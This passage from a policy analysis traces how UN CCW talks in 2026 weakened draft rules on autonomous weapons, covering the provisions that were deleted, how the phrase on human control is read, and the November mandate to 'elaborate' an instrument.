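The ICRC asked the group to restore that restriction and add a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Its proposed paragraph would prohibit developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or weapons whose target profile otherwise represents people. The quoted wording follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 mine treaty almost word for word. The ban would cover weapons "designed or used" this way, so it would also apply to a drone designed to attack vehicles if an army loaded it with a target profile for infantry.

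In August, the ICRC warned that such weapons endanger wounded and surrendering soldiers. It also warned that police forces might adopt them, although human rights law allows police to use lethal force only as a last resort, and that armed groups might acquire or modify them. The last two risks are good reasons to ban the weapons altogether, because a rule that only limits how armies use them in battle would do little about either.

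A gun crew chooses where each artillery shell lands and can cease fire when someone reports a white flag, whereas a drone without a radio link keeps looking for people. A general might object that a shell doesn't spare a surrendering soldier either. That objection is stronger for a drone with a good video link, whose operator could see the flag too. The ICRC's wording would also ban that drone if it selected people by itself.

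Neither addition seems to be in the adopted report. The UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president had renewed their joint call for new rules on 25 August. They did not ask for a blanket ban on autonomous weapons, as the Associated Press noted in *UN warns world is ‘dangerously close’ to letting machines autonomously target* (2026).

### What disappeared, and when

On 3 September the chair presented a revised draft. According to the United Nations transcript, he had removed the paragraph against making, stockpiling or transferring weapons that nobody could use lawfully, because he could not find a verb that every delegation would accept. Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted the removal. The chair had kept some terms, probably including "predictable" and "reliable", that certain delegations did not regard as agreed terms of humanitarian law, and had added an explanation of them.

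Most delegations that spoke could accept the draft. Switzerland called it the "minimum substantive basis" for going further and warned that any more deletions could endanger the whole package.

More deletions followed the next day. The Washington Post reported that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the document after the UN switched off its cameras and asked civil society observers to leave. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises the Post's account, which relied on documents and three people familiar with the talks. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts. Smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), a summary on the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网).

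Austria's statement the following week supports the outline of this account. In the United Nations transcript, its delegate complained that "a few delegations" had brought "partly fundamental changes" to the table at the last minute, but did not name them. The evidence for the individual deletions varies:

| Provision | When it disappeared | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Use only against objects that are military by nature | Before the July draft | The ICRC asked for its return in August |
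| No making, stockpiling or transfer of weapons that nobody could use lawfully | 3 September | The chair announced the removal |
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | 4 September | The ICRC found it in the July draft; the Post reported the removal |
| Ethical considerations | 4 September | The Post reported the removal; Panama regretted it a week later |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | 4 September | The Post reported the removal |
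| Limits on a weapon changing its own mission parameters | Probably late on 4 September | Türkiye referred to them that day; France listed them a week later among points that were missing or needed more work |

The provision on human review is the hardest to check. Taken literally, it would have banned all autonomous weapons, which no state that wanted to keep them could have accepted. The ICRC's list of provisions that the group had to keep does not include it. It may have concerned the types of target that planners load before launch, or software that suggests targets to an officer. Panama complained that practical guidance on applying human judgement and control had been deleted, which could refer to the same provision.

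If the provision covered only target lists that software prepares before an attack, deleting it was a serious loss, because an officer usually has time to check such a list.

### The American and Russian reasons

Neither government answered the Post's questions, but the American delegate had told the group on 3 September that the main remaining work was legal. The delegate said the text had to state legal principles accurately and make clear where it was stating something else. The delegate also pointed out that states are parties to different treaties.

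This explains why the United States might object to a sentence implying that the law requires "reliable" weapons, but not why the word was deleted altogether, since the group could have recommended reliability without calling it a legal duty. The Pentagon's directive already sets a similar standard for testing, and the Post noted that several of the directive's provisions resemble the deleted ones. The Trump administration may have wanted to keep such standards in a policy it can rewrite.

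Russia told the September preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. It also argued that autonomous weapons can significantly reduce the harm from attacks. That is possible only if the weapons reliably find the right targets, so the argument weighs against deleting the reliability requirement.

According to ifeng, South Korea's East Asia Institute attributed the deletions to the Trump administration's scepticism about international oversight of AI and Russia's distrust of Western-led norms. This is plausible background, but it does not explain the choice of particular words.

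### Control, judgement and accountability in the adopted report

The chair told the preparatory meeting that the adopted report requires control and human judgement to ensure that states comply with the law of armed conflict. The United States and Türkiye also spoke of "control and human judgment". The December draft had used the phrase "human judgement and control".

The new word order is less clear, because "human" may now describe only the judgement. A government could argue that software may exercise the control, as India did about the word "control" in 2025. France disagreed with that reading and said the text reaffirms that humans exercise control over these systems. Italy added that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly", which would include setting limits before a launch.

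Another United Nations transcript records a statement Türkiye made shortly before the group adopted the report. Türkiye said the references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use. It also said that the at least six paragraphs containing the word "must" only reflect existing obligations, and bind each state only to the extent of that state's own obligations.

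On that reading, "must" can require different things of different countries. Germany is a party to Additional Protocol I, so it must already review the legality of new weapons. Türkiye has not joined the protocol and wanted it understood that accepting the report did not give it the same duty.

Accountability was the firmest part of the December draft, but it too had probably been weakened by September. On 3 September the chair said he had adjusted two paragraphs near the end, where earlier drafts dealt with accountability, to reflect states' differing obligations. He had cut one of them to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". France later listed the practical implementation of accountability among the subjects that still needed work. The report still requires someone to answer for an attack, but it probably gives defence ministries less guidance on how to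 investigate one.

The other surviving requirement is that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. An earlier version would have required states to ensure this understanding. The chair changed it on 3 September, explaining that understanding is difficult to ensure.

### Why critics still wanted to negotiate from it

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the September report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but called it "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". In August, the ICRC had called the July draft a "strong and sufficient basis". That draft still contained the requirements of predictability and reliability, so the ICRC's praise does not necessarily apply to the September report.

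The critics had practical reasons to support negotiations based on the report despite its deletions. Treaty negotiators could restore what the experts had deleted within an agreed structure of prohibitions and restrictions. If campaigners had dismissed the report as too weak, governments that opposed a treaty could have asked for several more years of discussion. Support for negotiating had also grown. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states in August that were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text, including 66 CCW members, up from 42 states a year earlier.

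The deletions on 4 September showed that Belgium's delegate had been too hopeful in saying the day before that "the only way to build from here is up." Under the consensus rule, restoring a deleted word requires the agreement of the governments that removed it, and they can now point out that the group reached consensus without it.

### The ten drones under the adopted report

The drones count as autonomous weapons. The chair recorded before adoption that a weapon is covered if people choose only a category of targets and the weapon finds the individual targets in that category. This does not apply when the attackers have identified a particular formation to attack, and the Pentagon's directive makes the same distinction.

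If the commander also considered the civilian traffic, the launch probably satisfies the requirement of control and human judgement, because the limits set beforehand count as indirect control. Under Türkiye's interpretation, nobody needs to control the drones directly once they are in the air.

The deletion of "predictable" and "reliable" makes more difference if the army knows less about its drones. Suppose the engineers can say only that between 1% and 20% of strikes will hit a civilian object, depending on the dust and the light. The chance of at least one wrong strike among ten then lies somewhere between

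1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 10% and 1 − 0.80^10 ≈ 89%.

Under the July draft, a military lawyer could have objected that the drone was not adequately predictable, whatever the weather on the day. Under the adopted report, people must be able to understand the anticipated effects, and a commander can understand that the risk is anywhere from 10% to 89%. The lawyer therefore has one less argument for rejecting the drone before it reaches a commander, though the law against indiscriminate attacks might still forbid the launch.

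If the deleted provision on human review covered every target, the original launch would have violated it, but a version with an operator watching video might have complied. The ICRC's two additions would not have stopped the launch, because armoured vehicles are military by nature and the drones' target profile represents vehicles, even though there are people inside. The proposed ban would, however, have ruled out drones that target the crews as they climb out.

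### How "negotiate" became "elaborate"

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Magnus Løvold, who writes a newsletter on the laws of war, followed the changes in wording. As Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes it, the conference began badly on Monday when Russia blocked the agenda. Even so, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a deadline of only one year. The proposal then became weaker in stages:

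| Time | Wording under discussion |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate"; "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would specify and codify existing law and add rules "where appropriate" |
| Saturday, about 2 a.m. | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
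| Saturday, by 3:30 a.m. | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) lists Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama as the leading supporters of a binding protocol. It also cites a count by Stop Killer Robots of 98 states "supporting or open to" negotiating a binding instrument. Some of these states may only be open to negotiations, so fewer than 98 may have been pressing for a treaty. Even if all 98 were CCW members, any one of the 30 remaining members could block a decision.

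Løvold blames both Russia and the United States, but in his account of the last night he attributes specific refusals only to Russia. The Russian delegation reportedly objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and its head reportedly insisted that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to Jurist. It may not have needed to block anything itself because Russia was already refusing.

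The change of verb probably mattered less than the change of noun. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted the resulting treaty in 2024, so "elaborate" can refer to writing binding law. But that resolution specified a convention, whereas the CCW decision specifies only "an instrument", which could be another political declaration.

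### What the November decision requires

The conference gave the Group of Governmental Experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop the instrument. The group must also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. CCW members will then have to decide, and a single objection can again prevent a protocol.

The decision commits CCW members only to a process. Governments do not have to accept a text, and they face no penalty if the two years end without one. The decision does not restrict any weapon, require a radio link or oblige anyone to investigate a strike. Existing humanitarian law continues to apply, as it would have if the conference had failed.

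Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". It is a step forward because the new mandate is for an instrument, while the previous one was only for elements of an instrument. It is harder to call the step significant, because governments are no closer to agreeing on whether the instrument should bind them. The ICRC regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

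Even if the talks succeed, binding rules will take time. A CCW protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have consented to it, and it binds only states that have consented. If members adopted one at the end of 2028 and 20 of them consented immediately, it would take effect in mid-2029.

### The General Assembly and a separate treaty

No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, where resolutions on autonomous weapons have passed easily. On 5 November 2024 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved one by 161 votes to 3, with 13 abstentions (Human Rights Watch, 2024). When the full Assembly voted that December, Belarus, North Korea and Russia opposed it and 15 states abstained, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine. The committee approved the next resolution on 6 November 2025 by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots reports that 163 states supported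 what appears to be the 2026 resolution (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

These majorities are much larger than the 98 states that support or are open to negotiating binding rules, mainly because the resolutions are so undemanding that a government can vote for them and still oppose a treaty. In the 2025 resolution, the UN General Assembly called on CCW members to work towards completing the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (quoted in Stop Killer Robots, 2025). It also reaffirmed the existing rule that nobody may use a weapon that cannot comply with humanitarian law.

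The Assembly could go further and convene a treaty conference by majority vote, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. Alternatively, willing states could negotiate outside the UN, as states did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after finding the CCW too slow. Løvold argues that states serious about protecting people will now have to look beyond the CCW. In September, Panama suggested using article 8 of the CCW, which lets a majority of members call a conference on a new protocol. That would get around a refusal to start talks, but the CCW's practice of consensus could still prevent the conference from adopting anything.

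Some supporters of negotiations want to stay in the CCW. South Africa asked for a negotiating mandate in September but warned against moving the subject to another forum, because rival forums could deepen divisions between states. India and South Korea also warned of fragmentation, and Russia called discussion outside the CCW counterproductive. The United States voted against a separate 2025 resolution on military AI, which it thought risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association.

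The choice is between a text the main military powers might accept and a stricter one they probably would not. A separate treaty could include the ICRC's ban on targeting people and require live supervision near civilians. If the state that launched the ten drones had joined, those rules would have barred its commander from launching them. If it had stayed out, the treaty would have protected the ambulance crew only indirectly, for example by discouraging companies in member states from supplying the drones.

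The mine treaty is somewhat encouraging, because most countries joined it without the United States, Russia or China. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, have since left the mine treaty because they fear a Russian attack. They would be hard to recruit to a treaty that restricted their drones while Russia remained outside it.
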